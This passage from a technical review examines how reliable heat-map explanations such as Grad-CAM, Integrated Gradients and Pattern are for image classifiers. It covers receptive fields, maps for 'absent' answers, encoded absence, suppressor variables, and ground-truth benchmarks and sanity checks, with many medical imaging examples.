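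They then showed the network composite pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind strip. On average, the magnitude of the Grad-CAM map (the square root of the summed squares) within the strip was 22.7% of that of the whole map. Six other CAM variants also marked the strip, but HiResCAM's magnitude there was exactly zero. The proof by Draelos and Carin does not cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, but HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, so its map is still zero where the gradients are zero.

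Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem for a much simpler network with random weights. If the lower half of the grid is disconnected and there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is still positive wherever the image is not blank. This result is weaker than it may seem, since the value at a disconnected cell is as likely to be negative as positive until the rectifier sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The experiment with the trained network is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

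### What a cell's position means

The decomposition of the score is exact for cells, and a cell is not a piece of the image. The part of the image that can affect a cell's activation is its receptive field. It grows with every layer:

$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,d_{\ell-1},\qquad d_\ell=d_{\ell-1}\,s_\ell .$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $\ell$, $k_\ell$ is the width of the filter or pooling window, $s_\ell$ is the step by which it moves, and $d_\ell$ is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells. Both $r$ and $d$ start at 1. For VGG-16, whose filters are only three cells wide, the formula gives a distance of 16 pixels and a receptive field of 196 pixels at the last convolutional layer. A cell that appears as a small square in the overlay can therefore depend on most of a 224-by-224 image.

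In the blocked network, for example, the five rows of cells that remained connected cover roughly the top 80 rows of pixels in the overlay, but their receptive fields take in the top 170. HiResCAM has values only in those five rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that its map, enlarged to the size of the image, was blank over the lower 61%, although only 24% of the image was out of the network's reach. The map was therefore blank over more than a third of the image where the network could still use the pixels.

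A single pixel in the middle of the picture also lies in the receptive fields of 144 of the 196 cells, so a small lesion there could affect any of those 144. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field connect to the cell by more paths through the layers than pixels at its edge, so they usually affect it more. This is why the maps are often roughly in the right place, but training can override this tendency. The network may therefore have used a lesion even if the hot cell is beside it, or used something 80 pixels away even if the hot cell is on top of the lesion.

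## Heat-maps when the answer is "absent"

The answer "present" is correct if a scan contains a lesion anywhere, while "absent" is correct only if no part of the scan contains one. A heat-map divides an answer among locations in the image, which suits "present" better than "absent". In many negative images, little or none of the score comes from any particular location.

### Where the score for "absent" comes from

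Take the two-by-two example from the last section, with weights of 3 for channel A and −2 for channel B and a bias of −1, but set channel A to 0 everywhere. Only channel B's value of 2 at the bottom right remains, so

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=-1+\frac{-4}{4}=-2 .$$

The probability of "present" drops from 0.73 to 0.12, and the network answers "absent". The "present" map is blank after software sets its negative value to zero. The "absent" map, which has the opposite signs, shows a 4 at the bottom right. This cell supplies half of the score of 2 for "absent", and the other half comes from the bias, which does not correspond to any location in the image.

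Neither map marks what changed the answer. The new image differs from the old one only at the top left, where channel A used to be active, and both maps are 0 there.

Some methods include biases in the map. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes one, FullGrad, which divides the output among the pixels and the bias terms inside the network, so that the values in its map add up to the output. A convolutional layer adds its bias at every position of a feature map, so a map can show where that bias took effect. The final bias $b$ is added only once, after the averaging, so it has no position. Software can spread it evenly over the cells, but rescaling the map then removes it.

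Rescaling also shifts the zero point, which is more misleading here than in the earlier examples. The signed "present" map runs from −4 to 0, so rescaling changes the three empty cells from 0 to 1 and turns them red. Three quarters of the picture then look like evidence for "present", although the image contains none.

*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which uses Grad-CAM maps to train medical classifiers, avoids such cases by drawing maps only for findings labeled as present. A clinic can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which patients are healthy.

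### Blank and diffuse maps in practice

Several recent studies interpret the maps of negative cases as a good sign. The network in *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies brain scans as one of three kinds of tumour or "no tumour". For one healthy scan, which it classified with 100% confidence, the Grad-CAM map was broadly spread with no focus. The paper describes this map as "correctly encoding absence of pathology". A table in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) likewise lists "absence of focal lesion" as the clinical meaning of a diffuse, low-intensity map.

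In *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026), the maps of the eight normal cases with the lowest predicted probability of cancer were almost blank, which the paper considers consistent with the absence of suspicious findings. A few had weak activation near the image borders, which the paper attributes to remaining sensitivity to the background.

However, a blank map adds little information to a low score. In a one-output detector with global average pooling, the mean of the map is the score minus the bias, $z-b$. If the score is far below the bias, the map's negative values must outweigh its positive ones. The rectifier removes the negative values, which may leave little or nothing visible. A tumour that the network failed to detect could leave the map just as blank. The prostate figure and the healthy brain scan don't show whether this happens, because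 both include only correctly classified images.

A diffuse map may mean that a scan has no tumour, or that the map has missed one. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), maps of brain scans were often diffuse and frequently missed small tumours, which suggests that diffuse maps are too common in scans with tumours to be evidence of absence. The paper warns against taking its maps as evidence that the models rely on tumour tissue.

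Showing the maps for both answers can reveal more about a negative case. Liz, Tagarro and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Network Models for Pediatric Pneumonia Diagnosis*, gave their network two outputs for this purpose, although one would have been enough for the classification. They had 950 chest X-rays of children with pneumonia, 403 with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, often a sign of bacterial infection) and 547 with other infiltrates. "Absent" here means a different form of pneumonia, so the "non-consolidation" output may have positive evidence of its own.

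In one X-ray without consolidation, the network gave "non-consolidation" a probability of 99.9%, and the map for that output was clearly brighter than the map for "consolidation". But the "consolidation" map also marked the collarbone and diaphragm, where Liz and colleagues thought it should have marked nothing.

Another X-ray did show consolidation, in the upper left lung, but the network gave it a probability of only 26.3% and missed it. The "consolidation" map still marked the lesion. Liz and colleagues concluded that the network had misclassified the image but that the heat-map marked the evidence. These results are compatible, because the lesion may well have raised the presence score, but not by enough to outweigh the rest of the image and the bias. A probability of 26.3% corresponds to a presence score of about −1.0.

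However, the second map is not a reliable way to catch missed cases. The collarbone in the other X-ray was also bright on the "consolidation" map, so a bright spot there could be a missed lesion or something irrelevant. Liz and colleagues also averaged the maps of five networks. Together, the networks gave what appears to be the missed case a probability of 81%. Both average maps were bright, although Liz and colleagues thought only the "consolidation" map should have been.

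### What an explanation of "no tumour" has to cover

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, ask what would count as an explanation of "no tumour". They define an explanation as a set of pixels, together with their values, that meets two conditions and is as small as possible. Sufficiency requires that the network still answer "no tumour" if these pixels keep their values while the rest of the image varies. Necessity requires that some change involving at least one of these pixels would turn the answer into "tumour", with no part of the change superfluous. Other pixels may change too, as they would have to for a whole tumour to appear.

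Hardly any set of pixels meets these conditions in every possible image, so Chockler and Halpern attach a probability to each. Write $N$ for the network's answer, $X$ for the set of pixels, $x$ for their values, and $I_{X\leftarrow x}$ for an image $I$ in which those pixels have been given those values. The sufficiency of the explanation is then

$$\beta=\Pr\big(N(I_{X\leftarrow x})=\text{"no tumour"}\big).$$

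The corresponding number for necessity, $\alpha$, is the probability that a suitable change exists, among images that have these pixel values and receive the answer "no tumour". A good explanation has high values of both.

When an event is rare, a poor explanation of its absence can score high on both sufficiency and necessity. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, and far fewer have one at any given moment. In scans of a typical population, almost any single healthy pixel would therefore pass as an explanation of "no tumour", although nobody would accept one dark pixel as the reason for believing that a brain is healthy. Sufficiency is high because nearly all scans get this answer anyway, and necessity is high because changing the pixel, along with enough of its neighbours, would usually produce a tumour.

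Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and they require values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each.

Suppose, for example, that half of the scans contain one tumour each, at one of five equally likely sites, and that the network is never wrong. Giving the pixels at one site healthy values removes the tumour from a tenth of all scans, so the network answers "no tumour" in 60% of them. Each further site adds 10 percentage points, so reaching 100% takes all five. But the pixels of a tumour at any one site are enough to guarantee the answer "tumour". If only one scan in a thousand contains a tumour, $\beta$ is already about 0.999 before anyone examines a site.

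The usual software for finding explanations helps little when the answer is "absent". It ranks the pixels by importance and adds them, starting with the most important, until they are enough to give the answer. Chockler and Halpern pointed out that there is no obvious ranking for "no tumour", because a brain tumour can appear anywhere in the brain and every pixel matters equally. They added that no existing tool could explain absence.

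They compare their proposal to how a radiologist explains a negative finding to a colleague, by pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why the features there don't indicate a tumour. Accepting a lower $\beta$ has a similar effect, because the smallest adequate explanation then covers only the sites where tumours are most likely.

When doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, Chockler and Halpern suggest a simpler explanation, a grid of healthy pixels spaced too closely for any tumour to fit between them. For tumours of at least 10 by 10 pixels, the grid could use points 9 pixels apart, or about 600 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The grid is a good argument that the patient has no tumour, but it is a weaker explanation of the network's answer, because the network may react to something between the points that no doctor would call a tumour.

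### Could a heat-map cover every site?

If all the likely sites together explain the answer "no tumour", the ideal heat-map would highlight all of them. The diffuse maps in the brain-scan studies look a little like this. But whether an "absent" map highlights healthy tissue or leaves it blank can depend on how the network represents that tissue.

Two example networks each have one channel on a two-by-two grid. In the first, the channel is 1 where there is a tumour and 0 elsewhere, its weight is 8, and the bias is −1. In the second, the channel is 1 where the tissue is healthy and 0 where there is a tumour, its weight is −8, and the bias is 7. Both networks give the same score for every image: −1 without a tumour, 1 with a tumour in one cell, and 3 with tumours in two.

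| | Score, healthy scan | "Absent" map, healthy scan | Bias's share of the "absent" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel detects tumour | −1 | 0 in every cell | 1 |
| Channel detects healthy tissue | −1 | 8 in every cell | −7 |

The second network's map covers every site, as it should under Chockler and Halpern's answer, while the first network's map is blank. The standard display removes this difference by subtracting each map's minimum, which turns the second map's four 8s into four zeros, so both maps look blank. The same happens to any map on which every region matters equally.

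A heat-map can mark an absence if the absence has a fixed place. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 in having gaps on the left. The paper's heat-map of the 3 marks a missing stroke on the left as well as the horizontal bar in the middle.

That map was made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it. This preserves evidence both for and against the answer. If the background were black, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would assign the gap a value of zero, because its pixels would match the baseline. A tumour has no fixed location, so when one is absent there is no particular gap to mark.

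An experimenter could also reverse the occlusion test by pasting a tumour into each part of the negative image in turn and mapping the rise in the score. In both networks above, the score rises by 2 whichever cell of the healthy scan receives the tumour. If part of the grid were disconnected from the score, as in the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, the map would have zeros there. Such a map would show where the network would have reacted to this tumour, but a tumour of another size or contrast might give different results, and the pasted edges might also affect the score.

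Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, search for a change of this kind automatically. The group, which includes Chockler, considers explanations that mask parts of the image "less insightful" for negative answers. The reason follows from their own definitions. If a completely masked scan already gets the answer "no tumour", the smallest set of pixels sufficient for that answer is empty. Masking is also a poor test of necessity, because covering healthy tissue does not normally create a tumour.

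One method starts from the positively classified image most similar to the negative image. The existing tool ReX has already found a small set of pixels in that positive image that is enough for the positive answer. The program then moves the pixel values in a small rectangle of the negative image step by step towards the values in that set. If the answer doesn't change, the program enlarges the rectangle, and it stops once the image has changed too much. If the search succeeds, the result is an image that the network classifies as positive, with a small and known difference from the original.

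Kelly and colleagues tested this on all 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that two existing classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. They report that the method changed predictions and produced images closer to the originals than those from generative models. The classifier had missed a tumour in one brain scan, and a small edit to the scan was enough to switch its output to "tumour".

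The change doesn't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a harmless change that makes the classifier answer "tumour" exposes a weakness in it. But each search tests only one location, which the program takes from the similar image or a clinician chooses, so a successful change shows only that the network would have reacted there.

Another way to cover every site is to train a second network to judge each pixel. In *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification*, Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2022) froze a trained classifier and added a decoder that labels pixels as foreground or background. For tissue images with cancer, the decoder learnt from pixels drawn at random, mostly from hot regions of the class activation map for foreground and from cold regions for background. For images without cancer, it learnt to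 label every pixel as background.

On lymph node images from the Camelyon16 collection, the average score for locating cancer across three networks rose from 33.8 with plain class activation maps to 58.9. The score is the area under the pixel-level precision-recall curve, as a percentage. A network trained on full outlines scored 82.9.

Almost all of the improvement came from the images without cancer. With the VGG classifier, the score was 38.1 whether the decoder learnt from hot pixels alone or from cold ones too. Adding the cancer-free images raised it to 70.3. Cold regions were thus a poor guide to healthy tissue in these images, which counts against the assumption that such regions did not matter. In a smaller collection of colon images, which had no cancer-free samples in this sense, the cold pixels did help, raising the average from 71.9 to 77.8.

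For a healthy image, the decoder can label each pixel as "background", which a class activation map cannot do. But the decoder has learnt to leave healthy images blank, so its labels may not reflect why the frozen classifier's output was "absent".

### Evidence from what is missing

In the second of the two imaginary networks, the channel for healthy tissue falls when a tumour is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this encoded absence and study how trained networks use it. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. A unit with activation $f_j$ encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an image $x$, if adding the concept to the image lowers the activation:

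$$f_j(x\text{ with the concept})<f_j(x\text{ without the concept}).$$

To respond to the absence of a concept, a unit needs a negative weight from a detector for that concept and some other input that keeps it active when the concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues call this other input the positive potential. It can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or the bias.

The first test used a hand-built network modelled on motion detection in the fruit fly. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds to rightward motion only when leftward motion is missing. The Integrated Gradients map for this output marked the rightward motion but did not show that the absence of leftward motion mattered.

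Next they trained a small network to tell whether a picture contains a green pixel. Each picture was 32 by 32 pixels, mostly black, with 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels, and half of the 20,000 training pictures also had one green pixel. The network had two channels in each of two layers, global average pooling, two outputs and no bias. Training a network this small did not always succeed, so they used the best of five runs.

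The "no green" output was positive for pictures without a green pixel and negative for pictures with one. Its learned weights matched the mechanism exactly, with a negative weight for the channel that responds to green and a positive weight for the one that responds to red and blue. For a picture without green, the Integrated Gradients map for "no green" marked only the red and blue pixels. Those pixels contain no information about the answer, because both kinds of picture have the same range of them. The network has no bias to keep the "no green" score above zero, so the red and blue pixels do this instead.

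This map correctly shows where the score came from, but it can't show the green pixel that would have reversed the answer, because an attribution method can only assign values to what is in the picture. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network detects red and blue.

Hesse and colleagues address this by computing the map for one answer on images where the other answer is correct, which they call non-target attribution. In an image with a green pixel, the map for "no green" gives that pixel a negative value, which shows that green counts against that answer. They also look for the image patches that activate a unit least, since these should contain whatever suppresses it.

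A one-output detector needs no separate computation for the "absent" map. The maps for the two answers differ only in sign, so an ordinary signed map of a positive image already contains the information for both. Clipping the map or taking absolute gradients loses some of that information. Even a signed map shows only what the network reacts to in other images, not whether it would have reacted to a tumour in the lower left corner of a particular healthy scan.

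Hesse and colleagues applied a counterfactual method that swaps patches between images. It correctly identified the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on the presence of green, its absence or both.

### How common encoded absence is

Hesse and colleagues looked for the effect in ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. They then averaged the activation over all channels and images.

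| Patch pasted into the corner | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches lowered the activation only slightly, even though they cover part of the image and create unnatural edges. The least-activating patches lowered it by about two thirds in VGG19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50.

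The share is this high partly because the definition is broad. A channel qualifies if any pattern lowers its activation, and Hesse and colleagues searched many images for the patterns that lower it most. The effect may be useful, judging from three channels that they examined by eye. One of these responds to Border Collies, and its activation drops in response to features of the Leonberger, another breed of dog, which would help to tell the two apart.

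A change in a channel matters for a heat-map only if it can affect the answer. Hesse and colleagues pasted eight of the least-activating patches for the most important channel along the borders of images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. Suppression probably accounts for less than half of this effect, since a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, the figures fell to 8.2% for the least-activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. The remaining difference is a better measure of the effect of suppression alone, though they consider it conservative because the patches target only one channel.

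### A skin-lesion detector and a coloured patch

Attempts to remove a shortcut can also fail because of encoded absence. In one collection of skin photographs, benign lesions often have a coloured patch beside them, and networks learn to use the patch. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this under controlled conditions by adding a synthetic patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained a version of ResNet-50 on 1,168 images and evaluated it on 524.

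An existing technique for removing such shortcuts, which Hesse and colleagues call presence debiasing, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the map for the correct answer has large values inside the patch. Since only benign images had patches, this penalised the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". Their own version also penalises the map for "malignant" on the same images. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

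| Training | Benign, with patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Without debiasing, the network had learnt little except the patch. It called nearly every lesion without a patch malignant and every malignant lesion with a patch benign. Presence debiasing seemed to work on images without patches, where the network classified 66% of benign and 88% of malignant lesions correctly. But adding a patch to the malignant lesions reduced accuracy on them to 17%. The maps suggested that the absence of a patch still counted as evidence of cancer, because the patch now contributed little to the map for "benign" but was strongly negative in the map for "malignant".

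Penalising both maps raised the accuracy for malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. On images without patches, the average accuracy was 81%, the same as for a network trained without the shortcut. A patch still cut the accuracy for malignant lesions by more than half, from 88% to 43%, so Hesse and colleagues are too generous in concluding that they successfully removed the bias. They also chose the strength of the penalty by its results on unbiased images, which tends to inflate the 81%.

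The loophole in presence debiasing exists only when the network has two outputs. In a one-output detector, the maps for "benign" and "malignant" differ only in sign, so a penalty on absolute values inside the patch applies to both. With two outputs, one could instead penalise the map of the difference between the outputs.

Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative value in a non-target map does not by itself prove that the network has encoded the absence of a feature, because attributions are noisy and the reasoning assumes that removing the marked feature would leave something neutral in its place. They checked their own cases by inserting the feature and measuring the result. A green pixel lowered the average "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11, and the total negative attribution rose from 0 to 10.4. A coloured patch on malignant lesions lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73.

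In the skin images, however, the negative attribution was already 927 before the patch was inserted and rose to 1,469 afterwards. Most of the negative attribution was therefore present without the patch, and a reader could not have told from the map alone which part came from an encoded absence.

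## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If the heat-map of an ordinary photograph looks wrong, either the map or the network may be at fault, and it is impossible to tell which from the photograph alone. Experimenters therefore control the images or the network so that they know what to expect of a correct map. Some generate images in which they know exactly which pixels carry information about the label. Others replace a network's trained weights with random ones, or plant a shortcut in the training images, and check whether the maps change accordingly.

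### A feature that helps without being evidence

Suppose a detector uses two measurements from a scan. One, $x_1$, is the brightness of the spot where a lesion would be, and the other, $x_2$, is the brightness of healthy tissue nearby. Write $y$ for the label, here 1 for "present" and −1 for "absent". The scanner adds the same random amount of brightness, $\eta$, to both places:

$$x_1=y+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_1-x_2=y .$$

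The spot's measurement, $x_1$, does not reliably show whether a lesion is present. If there is a lesion but the scan is dark, with $\eta=-3$, then $x_1$ is −2, which looks like "absent". The healthy tissue's measurement, $x_2$, gives no information about the label on its own, because the scanner's brightness is unrelated to who has a lesion. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the label perfectly, so the best presence score is $z=x_1-x_2$, with weights of equal size for both measurements. The healthy tissue is a suppressor variable, which means that it is unrelated to the label but is needed to cancel the noise in the other measurement.

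Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case (XAI stands for explainable AI). The noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the weights of the best classifier are in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor therefore gets the larger weight in absolute value whenever $|c|\,s_1$ exceeds $s_2$. In one of their illustrations, $c$ is 0.8, $s_1^2$ is 0.8 and $s_2^2$ is 0.5, which gives a ratio of −1.01. The suppressor thus has slightly more weight than the feature that contains all the information about the label, although it contains none itself.

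The table shows what several methods make of the dark scan with a lesion, where $x_1=-2$, $x_2=-3$ and the score is 1.

| Method | Lesion spot, $x_1$ | Healthy tissue, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Saliency map (absolute gradient) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Occlusion, replacing the value with 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Covariance with the score | 1 | 0 |

The saliency map is equally bright at the lesion spot and in the healthy tissue. Integrated Gradients and occlusion attribute all the positive evidence for a lesion to the healthy tissue and count the lesion spot as evidence against one. This is arithmetically correct, because the network uses the dark healthy tissue to adjust for a dark scan. But a doctor who saw either map would look for the lesion in the wrong place.

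Only the last row, produced by a method called Pattern, leaves the healthy tissue blank. Pattern measures the covariance between each feature and the score across the training data. Here the score equals $y$, which doesn't vary with $\eta$, so the covariance is zero in the healthy tissue.

Wilming and colleagues derived such values for about a dozen methods. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of layer-wise relevance propagation all give the suppressor a nonzero value. So do LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that work with any classifier, and pixel flipping, a standard test of whether a map is faithful. Their formula for Integrated Gradients appears to contain an error, because the attribution for a linear classifier is the weight times the distance from the baseline, but this does not change the conclusion. The methods that give the suppressor zero, including Pattern, all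 use the statistics of the training data as well as the classifier.

The analysis did not cover class activation maps, but the same algebra applies if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two of the pooled channels that make up the presence score. A channel that responds to the brightness of healthy tissue would then get a negative weight and lower the map's values wherever that tissue is bright.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect with more than two features, using generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label determined a pattern of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance added blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the label, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

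They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets of 1,000 images each and measured how often a map gave an informative pixel a higher value than an uninformative one. Guessing would score 0.5. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and two methods that shuffle pixel values reached only about 0.6, while Pattern and its extension to neural networks, PatternNet, came close to 1. Relevance propagation and the shuffling methods gave the lower left corner, where the signal was undisturbed, much less importance than the upper right, and their maps mostly showed where the classifier was removing noise.

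### Tetrominoes on noise

Because linear classifiers are much simpler than convolutional networks, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built yes-or-no tasks, most of which require a non-linear classifier. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The network has to answer a question about a T shape and an L shape, and the correct map is known because a program places the shapes in each image.

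The linear task adds a shape to a background: a T near the top left means one answer, and an L near the bottom right means the other. The second task multiplies the shapes with the background instead. The third gives the shapes random positions and rotations. The fourth, called XOR, puts both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the answer depends on whether they match. Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise (in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated), smoothed noise, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. That makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each.

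Smoothing the background makes pixels beside the T resemble the background underneath it. These pixels become suppressors, because a network can use them to subtract the background from the shape, just as the detector above used the healthy tissue.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a small convolutional network with four convolutional layers and two outputs. The convolutional network's average accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 100% across the 12 datasets. They computed maps with 16 methods and took absolute values. Their measures included the share of a map's total value that lay on the correct pixels. For comparison, they used four maps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge detectors, which mark places where the brightness changes sharply.

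In most cases, the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, as expected from the suppressor argument. No method was best in every case. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, one of the edge detectors, beat nearly every method in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. Networks with similar accuracy could have very different maps. When the shapes moved, the convolutional network's maps were generally better than the fully connected network's, although both networks classified well.

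The edge detector's success is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the program blurred the background much more heavily than the shapes, leaving the outline of a tetromino as almost the only sharp edge in the picture. Clark and colleagues had also adjusted the contrast until the networks could do each task, which meant making the moving shapes very conspicuous. They advise taking those results "with a pinch of salt". Still, the methods had access to a network that solved the task, and the edge detector did better without it.

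The 16 methods include gradient saliency and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with another method, but not plain Grad-CAM or class activation mapping. The results therefore apply to pixel-level maps and do not show how well the coarser maps would perform.

A successor, *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), describes a platform that automatically scores new methods submitted by researchers. Besides the tetrominoes, it includes brain scans from healthy young adults, with three to five artificial lesions drawn into each slice. The network has to tell whether the lesions are regular or irregular in shape. An earlier study with these scans found that maps were better when the network had more pre-training, or pre-training on similar scans. However, every slice contains lesions, so a map could get a perfect score by marking all of them without showing what about their shape decided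 the answer.

### Should a map credit what the network uses?

All these benchmarks count heat on a suppressor as an error. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend this position in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero value only if the feature by itself is statistically associated with the label. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model has to adjust for age, and most methods will mark age as important. A doctor may then conclude that age is a risk factor, or reject a good model for relying on age.

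The reply is that a faithful map should show everything the network uses, including suppressors. In the lesion example, changing only the healthy tissue from −3 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to −2 and changes the answer to "absent". A map that left this tissue blank would hide a region the answer depends on. That region can also cause failures. If a new scanner no longer affected both places equally, the subtraction would add noise instead of removing it, and someone checking the detector would want to know.

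The critics concede part of this. Wilming and colleagues distinguish importance as influence on the model from importance as association with the label, and note that most methods are designed to measure influence. Both measurements in the example are important in that sense. Haufe and colleagues add that a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know exactly which features the model uses. They object that people rarely limit themselves to this use.

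No method can satisfy both the sensitivity requirement mentioned earlier and the association requirement. The scans (−2, −3) and (−2, 0) differ only in the healthy tissue and have scores of 1 and −2, so the healthy tissue must have a non-zero value to meet the first requirement, but a value of zero to meet the second.

No method can meet the association requirement from the network and the image alone. A different disease might brighten one spot and darken another, with independent noise of equal strength in each. The best score would again be $x_1-x_2$, but both spots would now be signs of the disease. A method that uses only the weights and the scan must give the same map in both situations, and in one of them that map is wrong by the association standard. Pattern can distinguish the two situations because it also uses the training data, which contain the missing information. Haufe and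 colleagues report that newer versions of Pattern for non-linear models have improved results on such benchmarks.

The XOR task shows that the association requirement has its own problem. In both classes, half of the T shapes and half of the L shapes are bright, and the rest are dark. No single pixel of either shape is therefore associated with the label, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid any heat on them. Clark and colleagues nevertheless count these pixels as correct and describe this as equivalent to the association rule. Relaxing the rule to admit the shapes as features that are informative only in combination with others would also admit suppressors such as the healthy tissue, because $x_2$ determines the label once $x_1$ is known.

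Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "depends on". Editing the healthy tissue in a stored scan changes the score, but turning up the scanner's brightness changes both places and leaves the score as it was. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether a model can be said to "use" such a feature. The edited scan is the more relevant case for a heat-map, because the methods work on the stored image. Heat on a suppressor is therefore correct as a description of the network, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the highlighted region is a sign of the detector's target.

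### Scrambling the weights

Even a map meant only to describe the network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. If the two maps are alike, the first contained little information about what the network had learnt.

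"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of several networks, including Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. It did this one layer after another, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed, whichever network was used and however many layers were randomised. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every rectifier on the way back to the pixels, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

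With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, the ranking of the pixels also stayed similar. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline probably persists because the formula includes the factor $x_i-x'_i$. With a black baseline, this factor is zero on the black background of a handwritten digit, so only the digit itself can get nonzero values, whatever the weights are. An unsigned display therefore keeps the part of the map that depends most on the image but loses the signs, which depend most on training.

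Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure of similarity. By structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two pictures look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation, however, still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and an analyst who saw only that map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

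The tests depend on the correct map for a random network looking different from the correct map for a trained one, but the two can look the same. For example, a detector might have two channels, both active only in the top left cell, with values of 4 and 2. With trained weights of 3 and −2, the class activation map has 8 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. With random weights of 1 and 1, it has 6 there and 0 elsewhere. The two maps are identical after rescaling, and both are correct because the score depends only on that cell in both networks.

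*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a related criticism, supported by experiments, that the outcome of the test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a correct map and an edge map may both cover it. The paper therefore builds images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and trains different networks on the same images to respond to different objects. In one case, the maps for the relevant network marked only the espresso, while the maps for the other networks marked both parts of the image. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these images, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

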